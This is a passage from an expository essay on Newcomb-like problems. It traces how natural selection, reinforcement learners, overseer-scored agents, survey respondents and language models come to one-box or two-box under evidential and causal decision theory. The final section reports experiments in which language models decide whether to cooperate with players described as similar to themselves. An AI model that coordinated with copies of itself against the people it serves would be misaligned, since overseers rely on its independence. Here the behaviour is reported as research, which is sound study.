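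The clone game also doesn't fit the simple form of the rule, because cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 against a defector and by 4 against a cooperator. The simple form works for the donation game, where a single cost and a single benefit are enough. Birch and Okasha (2015), in *Kin Selection and Its Critics*, point out that biologists use several versions of Hamilton's rule. One is always true, another is an approximation that assumes weak selection, and a third requires other restrictive assumptions.

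### Is selection evidential or causal?

Skyrms's result may not show that natural selection favours EDT, because biologists can also analyse the donation game with a calculation that looks causal and get the same answer.

In the direct-fitness approach, we count each player's own offspring, including those that result from others' help. This gives 2.1 for cooperators and 1.6 for defectors, a difference of 0.5. Part of the cooperators' 2.1 comes from gifts they received, which their own cooperation didn't cause. In the inclusive-fitness approach, we count the effects of each player's own action, multiplying the effects on her partner by R, which is 0.5 here. Cooperating reduces her own offspring by 1 and increases her partner's by 3, so the total effect is again −1 + 0.5 × 3 = 0.5.

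Martens (2019), in *Hamilton meets causal decision theory*, accepts that these two methods are mathematically equivalent, but finds direct fitness ambiguous about what causes what. He draws an analogy with the structure of causal decision theory and concludes that only inclusive fitness separates the causal variables properly. Most evolutionary theorists instead regard the two methods as descriptions of the same causal process.

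If Martens is right, a causal theorist can explain the evolution of altruism at least as well as an evidential one. CDT and EDT may still disagree about what a selfish player should do, even though the two calculations agree. The causal-looking calculation favours cooperation only because it gives weight to the partner's offspring. A CDT agent who cared about her partner half as much as about herself would cooperate in the donation game, but one who cared only about herself would defect.

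Correlations can also mislead us about what selection will favour. In Topper's version of the smoking lesion, a gene makes people more likely to smoke and to get cancer. He supposes that 75 per cent of smokers have the gene, but only 10 per cent of non-smokers do. Of those with the gene, 80 per cent get cancer, compared with 20 per cent of everyone else. Cancer lowers utility by 100 units, while smoking is harmless and raises it by 5. Smokers therefore average −60 and non-smokers −26.

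If we treat utility as fitness, smoking becomes rarer at first. But suppose children inherit the gene and the habit as separate traits from a single parent. Carriers score −75 if they smoke and −80 if they don't, while non-carriers score −15 if they smoke and −20 if they don't. Non-carriers who smoke have the highest score, so they eventually replace the other types, and everyone smokes. Comparing the average scores of smokers and non-smokers correctly predicts the decline in the first generation but wrongly predicts that smoking will die out.

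The disguised two-boxer is like the smoker without the gene: in both cases, a heritable variant separates two traits that at first went together. Someone can have the taste for smoking without the gene for cancer because neither produces the other. Similarly, a two-boxer can have an honest face if it can be faked. But if the predictor detects the disposition that will later produce the choice, no mutant can get both the million and the thousand. So one-boxers are safe from such mutants in the long run only when the predictor's evidence is hard to separate from the choice itself.

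### A conscience instead of a decision theory

Evolution might also produce one-boxers by changing what agents want. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, Frank (1987) notes that a blush can give away a lie and embarrass the liar, but that someone known to blush has a great advantage where people need to trust her. He develops a model in which people's tastes depend on how well those tastes help to solve problems like this, where people have to commit to actions they will later find unattractive. The tastes that emerge are very different from those economists usually assume.

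Parfit's hitchhiker shows how this could work. Suppose that breaking her promise to pay the driver 1,000 dollars would make the traveller feel as bad as losing 1,500. When she reaches the cash machine, she can reason as CDT recommends and still pay, because paying causes the outcome she prefers. If the driver can see that she has a conscience, she also gets home alive. Similarly, a CDT agent who felt more than 1,000 dollars' worth of shame at taking the transparent box would one-box.

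Parfit's original traveller couldn't get a lift because he never did what he believed would be worse for him. A traveller with a conscience never does either, at least if we treat her guilt as a harm to her. Natural selection, however, depends only on offspring or, in these examples, dollars. By that measure she makes a sacrifice when she pays at the machine, but drivers rescue her because she is the kind of person who will pay. A conscience can be imitated like any other signal, so it protects her only while drivers can tell a real one from a fake.

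### Many ways to be a one-boxer

A biologist who found a population of one-boxers could infer little about how its members think. An agent may one-box because EDT recommends it, because FDT or UDT does, because she would feel ashamed to take both boxes, or out of unquestioned habit. If the predictor is 99 per cent accurate about all of them, they all average 990,000 dollars, so selection favours none of them and their shares of the population change only by chance. If deliberating cost ten dollars, those who one-box out of habit would displace the rest.

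Albert and Heiner's model can't separate these types because all its one-boxers are backtrackers, so selecting for one-boxing automatically selects for backtracking. Cooper's theorem about Savage's postulates also concerns only which choices survive. Learning raises the same issue, since an agent who does what has worked well in similar problems ends up choosing as EDT recommends (Oesterheld 2018, *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*).

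Some of the types earn different amounts when they face a wider range of problems. EDT agents earn far less than FDT agents in the transparent Newcomb problem, so selection would remove them from a population that often faced it. CDT agents who leave the thousand because they would be ashamed to take it might still survive.

Topper simulates a population in which CDT, EDT and FDT compete, and also describes how FDT agents treat one another in a prisoner's dilemma. Each player scores 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect, while a lone defector scores 10 and the other player 1. FDT agents cooperate with their own copies and defect against CDT agents. If a share x of the population uses FDT and the rest use CDT, and players meet at random but know their partner's type, FDT agents average 4 + 3x and CDT agents average 4. A single FDT agent therefore has no advantage, but a small group of them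 will grow. An agent who simply cooperated with anyone of her own type would do equally well, without any theory about decision functions. A CDT agent who could pass for an FDT agent would score 10 each time she met a real one.

Selection can also nearly eliminate FDT agents while they one-box. Suppose they share a population with CDT agents and face the predictor who knows only the average. Each FDT agent reasons that if her decision function returned "two-box", all the others would two-box too and every opaque box would be empty. She therefore one-boxes as long as FDT agents make up more than 0.1 per cent of the population, because her chance of a million is then worth more than a certain thousand. CDT agents find full boxes just as often and take an extra thousand each time. One-boxing makes each FDT agent much richer than she would be if they all two-boxed, but CDT agents gain even more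 from it. FDT agents therefore become rarer until they reach 0.1 per cent, when they start two-boxing too.

The remaining types would choose differently if the sums changed. Suppose the transparent box holds 500,000 dollars and the predictor is right only 60 per cent of the time. One-boxing is then worth 600,000 dollars on average, and two-boxing is worth 400,000 + 500,000 = 900,000. An EDT agent therefore takes both boxes, while an agent with a fixed habit takes one and earns 300,000 dollars less on average. If their ancestors had often faced sums like these, selection would have favoured agents who respond to the stakes and the predictor's record. If their ancestors had only faced choices involving a million and a thousand dollars, selection could not have favoured one type over the other.

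## Does reinforcement learning produce one-boxing?

Natural selection changes which agents make up a population, while reinforcement learning changes a single agent. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its policy so that it more often does what has brought high rewards.

Many learners do this by keeping an action value for each action, an estimate of the reward that follows it. A learner that faces Newcomb's problem repeatedly would keep one estimate for one-boxing and another for two-boxing. After each round, it moves the estimate for the action it took a little way towards the reward it got. It usually takes the action with the higher estimate but sometimes tries the other, which is called exploration. Without exploration, a few unlucky rounds could make it abandon a good action permanently. An ε-greedy learner takes the action with the higher estimate except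 in a small share ε of rounds. A softmax learner is more likely to take an action the higher that action's estimate, and a temperature setting controls how much the difference between estimates matters.

Whether a reinforcement learner ends up one-boxing depends on what the predictor reads before she fills the box and on which rewards the learning method credits to each choice.

### When the predictor reads the policy

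Suppose the learner one-boxes with probability x, using a random number to choose in each round. The predictor can read x in the learner's code but can't foresee the random number, so she fills the opaque box with probability x, whatever the learner then does. One-boxing is therefore worth xM on average and two-boxing xM + k, as with the predictor who knew only the population's average.

| Probability of one-boxing | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing | Average reward |
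|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 900,000 | 901,000 | 900,100 |
| 0.5 | 500,000 | 501,000 | 500,500 |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 101,000 | 100,900 |
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Suppose the learner keeps each policy long enough to estimate the value of each action accurately, then makes the better action a little more likely. Two-boxing is better by 1,000 dollars in every row, so the learner moves down the table and ends up with 1,000 dollars a round. Its estimates are right at every step, but they don't include how its policy affects what is in the box.

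By contrast, a learner that scores whole policies ends up always one-boxing. It might one-box with probability 0.5 for a thousand rounds and with probability 0.6 for another thousand, then keep whichever policy earned more. The first earns 500,500 dollars a round on average and the second 600,400. If x is the probability of one-boxing, the average reward is xM + (1 − x)k. This increases with x at a rate of M − k, so it is highest when x is 1.

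Policy-gradient methods also adjust the policy directly, in the direction that seems to raise average reward. One might expect them to one-box too, but the usual way of estimating that direction gives the same answer as action values. After one-boxing, the learner raises x in proportion to the reward divided by x. After two-boxing, it lowers x in proportion to the reward divided by 1 − x. (The divisions correct for how often each action comes up.) The average push on x is therefore

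x · (xM)/x − (1 − x) · (xM + k)/(1 − x) = −k.

To find the true slope, write r₁ and r₂ for the values of one-boxing and two-boxing. The average reward is xr₁ + (1 − x)r₂, and its slope is

(r₁ − r₂) + xr₁′ + (1 − x)r₂′ = −k + M,

where r₁′ and r₂′ are the rates at which the two values change with x. Both equal M, because a higher x means a fuller box. The usual estimate includes only the first bracket, since it treats the environment as fixed. It comes out at −1,000 when the true slope is 999,000, so the learner moves steadily in the wrong direction.

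### When the predictor reads the action

Now suppose the predictor also gets a noisy reading of the random number, so that she forecasts the action itself and is right 90 per cent of the time, whichever action it is. The learner now earns 900,000 dollars on average when it one-boxes and 101,000 when it two-boxes. A value learner soon prefers one-boxing. Neither average changes with x, so the usual policy-gradient estimate, now 799,000, is correct.

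Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated learners with this kind of predictor, running each learner for 10,000 rounds and averaging over 50 runs. The learner is an underwater robot that can repair a leaking oil well or leave it. Repairing costs 2,000 if the prediction was right and 4,000 if it was wrong, while leaving the leak costs 3,000 if right and 1,000 if wrong. Whatever the prediction, leaving the leak costs 1,000 less, so it corresponds to two-boxing. But repairing has the lower expected cost when the predictor is right more than 75 per cent of the time. The value learners came to leave the leak when accuracy was low and to repair it when accuracy was high. Near 75 per cent, one of them chose more or less at random. In a prisoner's dilemma with a partner whose probability of repairing was fixed, learners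 rewarded only for their own results stopped repairing.

Oesterheld (2018) gives a general argument for such results in *Doing what has worked well in the past*. Nobody can observe what would have happened if an agent had chosen differently, so it is hard to test a decision theory against experience. But an agent can follow the law of effect, which is to repeat the actions that were followed by high rewards in similar problems. The average reward that followed an action is an estimate of the expected reward given that action, and an EDT agent maximises that expected reward.

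Whether a learner one-boxes depends on which past problems it counts as similar. Suppose again that the predictor reads only the policy, and that a learner has played 100 rounds with a 0.9 probability of one-boxing and 100 with a probability of 0.1. It will have one-boxed about 100 times and found a full box in 82 of them. It will also have two-boxed about 100 times, with a full box in 18. Over all 200 rounds, one-boxing averages 820,000 dollars and two-boxing 181,000, although two-boxing did better by 1,000 dollars within each set of 100. A learner that counts all 200 rounds as similar will one-box, and one that counts only rounds played under its present policy will two-box. Likewise, an EDT agent who already knows her own policy learns nothing more about the box from her action, so she takes both boxes.

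### Policies that a value learner can settle on

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) prove a general result about value learners and predictors that read policies. Linsefors described this joint work as a selection theorem. Their motivating example is a self-driving car whose manufacturer has it choose a careful or an aggressive style at random each morning, without other drivers knowing which. Careful days bring fewer collisions but slightly longer journeys, so the experiment favours careful driving. But once many such cars are on the road and people know that they drive carefully, other drivers cut in front of them. Journeys become much longer and some of the safety benefit disappears.

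In a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, the next state and the reward may involve chance, but they depend only on the current state and the action. Bell and colleagues define a Newcomblike decision process as one in which the next state and the reward may also depend directly on the agent's policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5, and the opaque box holds 10 with a probability equal to the policy's probability of one-boxing. They point out that if the agent can't randomise unpredictably and the predictor forecasts its action with fixed accuracy, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process. They think their version is more realistic for AI, because a program can at least act pseudo-randomly, while someone who knows its source code can work out the probabilities of its actions.

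A policy is ratifiable if it chooses only actions that are best given that the agent follows that policy. Bell and colleagues prove that if a value learner's policy converges, the policy it converges to is ratifiable in every state the learner keeps visiting. They assume that the learner eventually takes only, or almost only, the actions it estimates to be best, and that if its policy converges, its value estimates become accurate for that policy. Standard update rules such as Q-learning and SARSA meet the second assumption when the learner never stops exploring, its learning rates are suitable, and the environment changes continuously with the policy.

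To sketch the proof, suppose a learner settled on one-boxing. The box would nearly always be full, so one-boxing would yield about 10, but whenever the learner tried two-boxing it would get about 15. A learner with accurate estimates would therefore switch. Two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy in this problem, so no such learner can converge to one-boxing, the policy that yields the most.

The result weakens if the learner stops exploring. The actions it keeps taking must still be equally good under its policy, but an action it has given up may be better. A learner that happened to one-box early could keep one-boxing forever, because it never discovers the extra 5 from two-boxing.

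Ratifiable policies can do very badly. In another example from the paper, there are two actions, and the first always gives 1 more reward than the second. Whichever it takes, the agent loses 100 times the squared difference between ½ and its probability of taking the first. The best policy takes the first action 50.5 per cent of the time and averages about 0.5. The only ratifiable policy always takes the first action and gets −24 every time. A problem can also have several ratifiable policies, some better than others. Suppose two players who share a policy get 2 each if both choose *a*, 1 each if both choose *b*, and nothing if their choices differ. Always choosing *a* and always choosing *b* are both ratifiable, but always choosing *a* gives twice the reward.

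Some philosophers hold that a rational decision must be ratifiable, and others disagree. Bell and colleagues proved that certain learners can converge only to ratifiable policies. Their theorem is about how these learners behave, so it holds whichever philosophers are right.

### Learners that never settle

A ratifiable policy exists in every Newcomblike decision process that changes continuously with the policy, but a learner may not be able to reach it. In Death in Damascus, a problem from Gibbard and Harper, you must choose between staying in Damascus and fleeing to Aleppo. Death has predicted your policy and is waiting where he expects you to be. If he chooses each city with the same probability as you do, the best policy is to toss a fair coin, which is also the only ratifiable one. An ε-greedy learner always chooses one city with higher probability than the other, so it can't converge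 to any policy.

Bell and colleagues tested softmax learners, which can randomise, on a version of Death in Damascus in which meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0 and surviving is worth 10. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo with probability two-thirds. The researchers lowered the temperature at various speeds, with at least 20,000 runs of 5,000 rounds at each speed. The learners reliably reached the best policy when the temperature fell slowly enough.

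Slow cooling doesn't always help. Bell and colleagues constructed the Repellor Problem, which has three actions and in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose each with equal probability. A softmax learner whose policy comes close to this one tends to move away again, and they prove that it almost certainly never settles. They suspect, but haven't proved, the same of a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win is worth 1, a loss −10, and the opponent copies the learner's probabilities. In five runs of this game, an ε-greedy learner kept switching between actions at longer and longer intervals.

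Failing to settle can even help a learner in Newcomb's problem. The earlier learner moved to two-boxing because it kept both estimates accurate for its current policy. Most learners update only the estimate for the action they took, so the other estimate can go out of date. Suppose such a learner explores in 10 per cent of rounds, moves an estimate a tenth of the way towards each new reward, and currently prefers one-boxing. For simplicity, suppose also that each reward equals its average. The estimate for one-boxing is then 900,000, and exploration slowly raises the estimate for two-boxing towards 901,000. Once that estimate passes 900,000, the learner prefers two-boxing and the predictor fills the box only 10 per cent of the time. The next time the learner takes both boxes, it gets 101,000 and its estimate for two-boxing falls to about 820,000. Its estimate for one-boxing is still 900,000,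 so it switches back. It then needs about 42 exploratory trials, or roughly 420 rounds, before two-boxing looks better again, so it prefers one-boxing nearly all the time.

The theorem doesn't apply to this learner, because its policy never converges. Bell and colleagues also give results about how often a learner takes each action in the long run if its exploration falls to zero. These results allow a learner to one-box in almost every round without ever settling on it, because habitual two-boxing earns less than habitual one-boxing. But they give only necessary conditions, so they don't show that any particular learner will do this. The claim that value learning leads to two-boxing is therefore safe only for learners whose value estimates keep up with changes in their policies.

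### Retraining and planning over policies

Engineers face a related problem when the world adapts to a system they have trained and released. *Performative reinforcement learning* is the study of learning in such environments. A policy is performatively stable if it is the best response to the environment it brings about. This condition is close to ratifiability. A policy is performatively optimal if it earns the most reward once we count its effect on the environment. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who reads policies, two-boxing is performatively stable and one-boxing is performatively optimal.

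Repeated retraining is the usual method in this field. The engineer releases a policy, treats the resulting environment as fixed, finds the best policy for it, and releases that. If she starts with a one-boxer, she finds that the opaque box is always full and retrains the system to take both. The box is then always empty, so further retraining changes nothing. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that earlier work aimed only for stable policies, which may be suboptimal, and seeks an algorithm that converges to the optimal one. Retraining isn't guaranteed to reach even a stable policy. According to *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026), existing convergence results need strong, hard-to-check assumptions about how sensitive the rewards and transitions are to the policy.

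A learner could avoid the difficulty by learning to predict the total reward of a whole policy. Bell and colleagues mention this approach but say its practicality remains to be seen. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent that compares whole policies differently. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory for agents that can't assign a probability to every way the world might be. Such an agent uses ordinary probabilities where it has them, and otherwise judges each policy by the worst case it considers possible.

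In their Newcomb test, the transparent box holds 1 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. The predictor reads the agent's probability of one-boxing, x, and her accuracy, p, ranges from 0.5 to 1. She forecasts one-boxing with probability x(2p − 1) + (1 − p). The average reward is ten times this probability plus 1 − x. It rises with x when 10(2p − 1) is greater than 1, so one-boxing is the best policy when p is above 0.55 and two-boxing is best when p is below it. Averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent chose the best policy in both cases.

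The agent doesn't learn anything in this test, because Aryal and colleagues give it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance. Any planner that compared whole policies by their average reward would make the same choices. They note that EDT also recommends one-boxing when the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55, but they think it does so for the wrong reason. An action-value learner in the same environment would find that two-boxing yields 1 more reward under every policy, even with a perfect predictor.

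Their evidence about learning comes from a problem without a predictor. One of two levers gives a reward 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent. In risky worlds, the better lever also sometimes loses the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to being in a risky world. When 99 per cent of worlds were risky, it lost a median of 9.6 compared with an agent that knew everything. A standard Bayesian agent did equally well if it started with the right probability, but lost 609.6 if it started out believing that only 1 per cent of worlds were risky. When only 1 per cent were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent lost 39.6, and a Bayesian that started with the right probability lost 0.4. Worst-case reasoning protects the agent from a badly wrong starting belief, but the agent does moderately worse when the danger is rare.

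Vanessa Kosoy, one of the originators of infra-Bayesianism, argued earlier, in the comments on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), that reasoning of this kind can help against some predictors. Her argument applies to Soares and Fallenstein's share-trading AI, which receives a demand for 100 million dollars. Suppose the AI faces this problem repeatedly. It might believe that a scandal happens 0.4 per cent of the time whatever it does, in which case it can limit its average loss to 0.6 million dollars by refusing to pay. It might also believe that paying prevents a scandal, which fits everything it has seen. But under this belief, the AI doesn't know how often the demand will arrive, so it can guarantee only that it will lose no more than 150 million. An agent that looks for the best guarantee therefore refuses, whereas an EDT agent pays.

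### When an overseer gives the reward

So far the learner's reward has been the money it receives, but a designer may instead have a person or another program assign a score. In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent that tries to get the highest score from an overseer, who wants the score to reflect how well things have gone. The agent uses a decision theory to choose the action that should bring the highest score, and the overseer may use another to work out how much an action is worth.

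If the overseer waits until she can count the money, her decision theory makes no difference, because CDT and EDT agree about the value of money she has already seen. The agent's choice then depends on its own theory. It takes both boxes if it follows CDT, since that would cause a higher count, and one box if it follows EDT.

Now suppose the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took. If she uses EDT and the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, she scores one-boxing at 900,000 and two-boxing at 101,000. If she uses CDT and thinks the box equally likely to be full or empty, she scores one-boxing at 500,000 and two-boxing at 501,000. The agent's action causes the score, so the agent picks the action with the higher score whether it uses EDT or CDT itself.

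| What the overseer does | CDT agent | EDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Counts the money | Takes both boxes | Takes one box |
| Sees only the choice and scores it by EDT | Takes one box | Takes one box |
| Sees only the choice and scores it by CDT | Takes both boxes | Takes both boxes |

After the agent has one-boxed, even an overseer who accepts CDT thinks the opaque box is probably full, so 900,000 is her most accurate estimate of what the agent has earned. But accurate scores will train the agent to one-box, which she considers a mistake. To train it to two-box, she has to give scores she knows are inaccurate.

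Oesterheld concludes that if a designer wants the overseer's decision theory to determine what the agent does, the overseer should assign scores before seeing the results. These scores will be less accurate, which may slow learning. If the overseer considers both the action and its results, the designer needs to make sure that the overseer and the agent use the same theory. Oesterheld assumes that the agent has already learned how the world works and follows either CDT or EDT, and he leaves open which theory, if any, describes actual learning algorithms. The worked examples suggest that there may be no single answer, since the same value learner can one-box against one predictor and two-box against another.

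### Does repetition change the problem?

A learner needs many rounds, but the agent in Newcomb's original problem chooses only once. *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners’ Dilemmas* uses game theory to argue that you should take one box if the problem repeats indefinitely and both if you face it once. When the problem repeats, leaving the thousand in one round may lead to a full box in a later round, which is an ordinary causal benefit. If so, a learner that one-boxes is doing what CDT also recommends, and its behaviour is no evidence about the original problem.

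This objection is right about predictors who learn from past choices. Suppose the predictor expects you to do what you did last time. One-boxing costs you 1,000 dollars today and puts an extra 1,000,000 dollars in tomorrow's box, so a CDT agent one-boxes as long as a dollar tomorrow is worth more to her than a tenth of a cent today. A learner will do the same only if it credits tomorrow's reward to today's action. If it has a steady policy and counts only immediate rewards, it finds the box full equally often whichever action it takes, and learns to take both boxes.

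In the thread under Finnveden's post, Kosoy first claimed that any reinforcement-learning algorithm will learn to one-box in the repeated problem, because it comes to believe that taking one box makes the money appear. Bell and colleagues' theorem shows that this claim is too general. In a later comment, Kosoy said that a learner will one-box if the predictor learns from the learner's past choices, but two-box if the predictor only analyses its source code. Demski replied that an agent may also care little about later rounds, or know that this is the last one. It then has no future reward to protect, so it takes both boxes, and a predictor that foresees this withholds the money. If everyone knows which round is last, the same reasoning can apply to earlier rounds.

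The objection also applies to the learner that tests whole policies. It chooses a policy before the predictor reads it, so choosing a one-boxing policy causes the box to be full. A CDT agent would make the same choice, for the same reason that she would rewrite herself to one-box before a predictor examined her.

But repetition doesn't explain why a value learner one-boxes when the predictor reads its actions. Suppose each round has a new predictor who knows nothing about earlier rounds and gets a noisy reading of that round's random number. One-boxing then has no effect on any later box. The learner one-boxes even if it counts only immediate rewards, because one-boxing has earned it 900,000 dollars on average and two-boxing 101,000. The earlier rounds only supply it with data. A CDT agent who knew how the predictor worked would take both boxes every time.

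A causal decision theorist can reply that the learner has misread its data. Trying an action at random is a good way to find out what it causes only if nothing else connects the trial with the result, but here the predictor partly foresees each trial. If the learner explored by tossing a coin whose result the predictor couldn't foresee, it would find the box full equally often either way and learn that taking both pays 1,000 dollars more. So the learner's success doesn't show that one-boxing causes the money to be there, though evidential decision theorists never claimed that it did.

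Even a one-off problem can give a CDT agent a causal reason to one-box. *When to take one box, when to take two* argues that nearly perfect predictions would require an accurate simulation of the participant's thoughts, and that CDT then recommends taking one box. She might then be in the simulation herself, just as Parfit's hitchhiker may pay in case the driver is only imagining her. The predictor with the noisy reading doesn't simulate anyone and is right only 90 per cent of the time. With this predictor, CDT still recommends taking both boxes, but value learners still learn to take one.

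## How do people and AI models answer Newcomb-like problems?

Theorems about learning apply to simplified agents, but researchers can also ask people and language models what they would do in Newcomb's problem. The answers are easy to collect but hard to interpret, because agents that make decisions in quite different ways can give the same answer.

### Philosophers

In 2009, David Bourget and David Chalmers included Newcomb's problem in the first PhilPapers Survey, which went mainly to faculty at leading philosophy departments. Of 931 respondents, 21.3 per cent accepted or leaned towards one-boxing and 31.4 per cent two-boxing. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports on a second survey, which asked around 2,000 philosophers 100 questions in 2020. In that survey, 31 per cent favoured one-boxing and 39 per cent two-boxing, according to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*.

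Both camps look larger in 2020 partly because that year's percentages leave out 714 people who skipped the question or didn't know the problem well enough, while the 2009 percentages include such people. Counting them lowers the 2020 shares to about 19 per cent for one-boxing and 23 per cent for two-boxing. Among philosophers who took a side, two-boxers made up about 60 per cent in 2009 and 56 per cent in 2020, though the second survey covered many more departments.

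Specialists are much less divided. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, an analysis of the answers by field, reports that 21 per cent of 48 decision theorists favoured one box and 73 per cent two. At departments like those in the first survey, only two fields, aesthetics and Greek and Roman philosophy, preferred one-boxing, and each had fewer than 20 respondents. Decision theorists may favour two boxes because they understand the arguments better, because of what their teachers believed, or because the subject attracts people who already think that way. A survey can't separate these explanations. It also records only which answer philosophers accept, and someone who accepts the case for two-boxing might still take just one box if a million dollars were at stake.

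### Everyone else

Most studies of non-philosophers have found a majority of one-boxers. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reviews three earlier sets of answers and adds two experiments. The oldest answers come from *Scientific American* readers who wrote in after Martin Gardner discussed the problem there. MacCrimmon and Larson ran the first controlled study in 1979, but some of their 19 participants may have thought their choice could affect the earlier prediction.

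In *Thinking through uncertainty*, Shafir and Tversky (1992) tried to exclude this thought by replacing the mysterious predictor with a fictitious computer program that based its predictions on a database. Of their 40 participants, 26 still took one box. Shafir and Tversky attributed this to "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if they could influence something already settled, without really believing that they can.

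| Study | People counted | Share who one-boxed |
|---|---|---|
| Gardner's readers, 1974 | 652 | 74% |
| MacCrimmon and Larson, 1979 | 19 | 89% |
| Shafir and Tversky, 1992 | 40 | 65% |
| *The Implicit Decision Theory*, first experiment | 99 | 85% |
| *The Implicit Decision Theory*, second experiment | 92 | 34% |

Shafir and Tversky also found that people cooperated more in a prisoner's dilemma when they didn't know the other player's choice than when they did. EDT recommends the same pattern to someone who expects the other player to choose as she does, because her choice is evidence about the other player's only until she learns what the other player chose. So the pattern, which looks irrational if defecting is better either way, might come from quasi-magical thinking or from treating one's own choice as evidence.

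The two newer experiments used a game show. The host offers you $1,000, which you can take or refuse. Before the show, a machine predicted your choice and put $1 million in your bank account if it expected you to refuse. The machine has made two million predictions without an error. Refusing corresponds to one-boxing. In the first experiment 84 of 99 people refused, but in the second 31 of 92 did.

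The second experiment recruited people through another website and added a sentence explaining that the machine bases its prediction on information it collects about you before the show. It also asked four comprehension questions instead of two, so that participants had to think about cases in which the machine was wrong. *The Implicit Decision Theory* suggests that, of these three changes, the questions mattered most. Someone who has worked out what she would get if the machine had made a mistake can see that her choice doesn't affect whether the money is already in her account. Shafir and Tversky had also explained how their predictor worked, yet most of their participants one-boxed.

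This is plausible, but the researchers excluded over 70 per cent of participants in each experiment, mostly for misunderstanding the stories or failing attention checks. The second test was harder, so it may have selected different people as well as changing how they thought. Participants also received a flat fee of $1 or $1.50, so nothing depended on their answers.

The participants also had to imagine waking up after a hard night, unable to remember what they had chosen, and say which choice they would prefer to learn they had made. A causal decision theorist who cares only about money would take the thousand on the show but hope to learn that she had refused it, because then she would almost certainly be a millionaire. In the second experiment, 56 of the 61 two-boxers preferred to learn that they had taken the thousand. They may have understood the question as asking whether they stood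 by their choice. If not, their answers suggest that most of them made the choice CDT recommends without distinguishing between what a choice indicates and what it causes, as CDT's defenders do.

One-boxers are also hard to classify, because someone who thinks that refusing the money will cause the machine to have paid her a million should refuse under CDT too. *The Implicit Decision Theory* suggests that many people follow a rule of thumb that treats any very strong correlation as causal. If so, their one-boxing is better evidence of their beliefs about causes than of which decision theory they follow.

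### Knowing a theory and favouring it

A large language model is an AI system that learns to produce text by training on a huge amount of it. Developers then usually train it further to give answers that people find helpful. If a language model takes both boxes, it may have rejected the evidential argument or failed to understand it.

In 2024, Oesterheld and several co-authors released a dataset of questions that helps to distinguish models that misunderstand a decision theory from models that understand it but don't follow it. Its capability questions are about what a theory recommends in a given scenario, and they have right answers. Its attitude questions are about what the model itself would do, or which view it finds more convincing. For example, a capability question might be what EDT recommends in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of oneself, and an attitude question might be whether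 the model would cooperate. A model that answers "cooperate" to the first and "defect" to the second understands EDT but doesn't follow it here. A model that gets the first question wrong may just be confused.

Oesterheld and his co-authors found that models with higher capability scores tended to favour EDT over CDT. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) note in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that Anthropic reported the same trend in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which describes the model's tests.

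Models that are better at decision theory tend to favour EDT more, but better reasoning may not be the cause. All the models might lean towards EDT to the same degree, with the weaker ones making more mistakes in applying it. One test of this explanation compared questions about the same scenario. A model's overall capability still helped to predict its attitude after controlling for how well it understood that scenario, so mistakes don't seem to be the full explanation. Newer models also differ from older ones in their training data and training methods, and either difference could change their attitudes without any improvement in reasoning.

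The trend also can't show that models prefer EDT to FDT, because the two theories agree on most of the dataset's questions. A few attitude questions also measure views about things other than decision theory. One asks whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her agent will learn to choose as CDT recommends. "No" counts as the answer closer to CDT, but it might instead reflect the view that assistants have no such duty.

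### Playing against a similar model

Kundu and colleagues had nine models play a prisoner's dilemma instead of asking for their opinions. They gave each model made-up percentages between 0 and 100 for its similarity to the other player, and collected ten answers at each level.

When given no information about similarity, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected almost every time. Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at 0 per cent similarity and always cooperated at 100 per cent. They reached full cooperation between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in seven out of ten answers at 80 per cent similarity, but stopped cooperating at higher levels. GPT-4o chose roughly at random throughout.

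Kundu and colleagues used another model to classify the reasoning that the players wrote out before choosing. This reasoning was mostly about maximising the player's own payoff, and seldom mentioned the welfare of both players. As similarity increased, more players appealed to "superrationality", Douglas Hofstadter's idea that players who reason alike should cooperate because they will reach the same conclusion. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker it couldn't influence, and so defected, as CDT recommends.

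Many of the others treated the similarity score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. This is close to EDT, but a model still has to decide what the other player will do if she doesn't make the same choice. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. If the similarity is s, cooperating is worth 2s. The value of defecting depends on the extra assumption:

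| If the other player doesn't choose alike, she ... | Value of defecting | Cooperate when s is above | Choice at s = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects anyway | 1 | 0.5 | Cooperate (1.4 against 1) |
| Does the opposite | 3 − 2s | 0.75 | Defect (1.4 against 1.6) |

The models usually made the first assumption and occasionally the second. A model that defects at 70 per cent similarity might therefore be following CDT, or it might be following EDT and making the second assumption.

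Some models cooperated for reasons that no decision theory supports. Kundu and colleagues told five models that the similarity score came from random coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek and Gemma 4 mostly treated the score as irrelevant, and even they sometimes cooperated when it was 100 per cent. An agent following EDT should respond to similarity only when it is evidence about what the other player will do.

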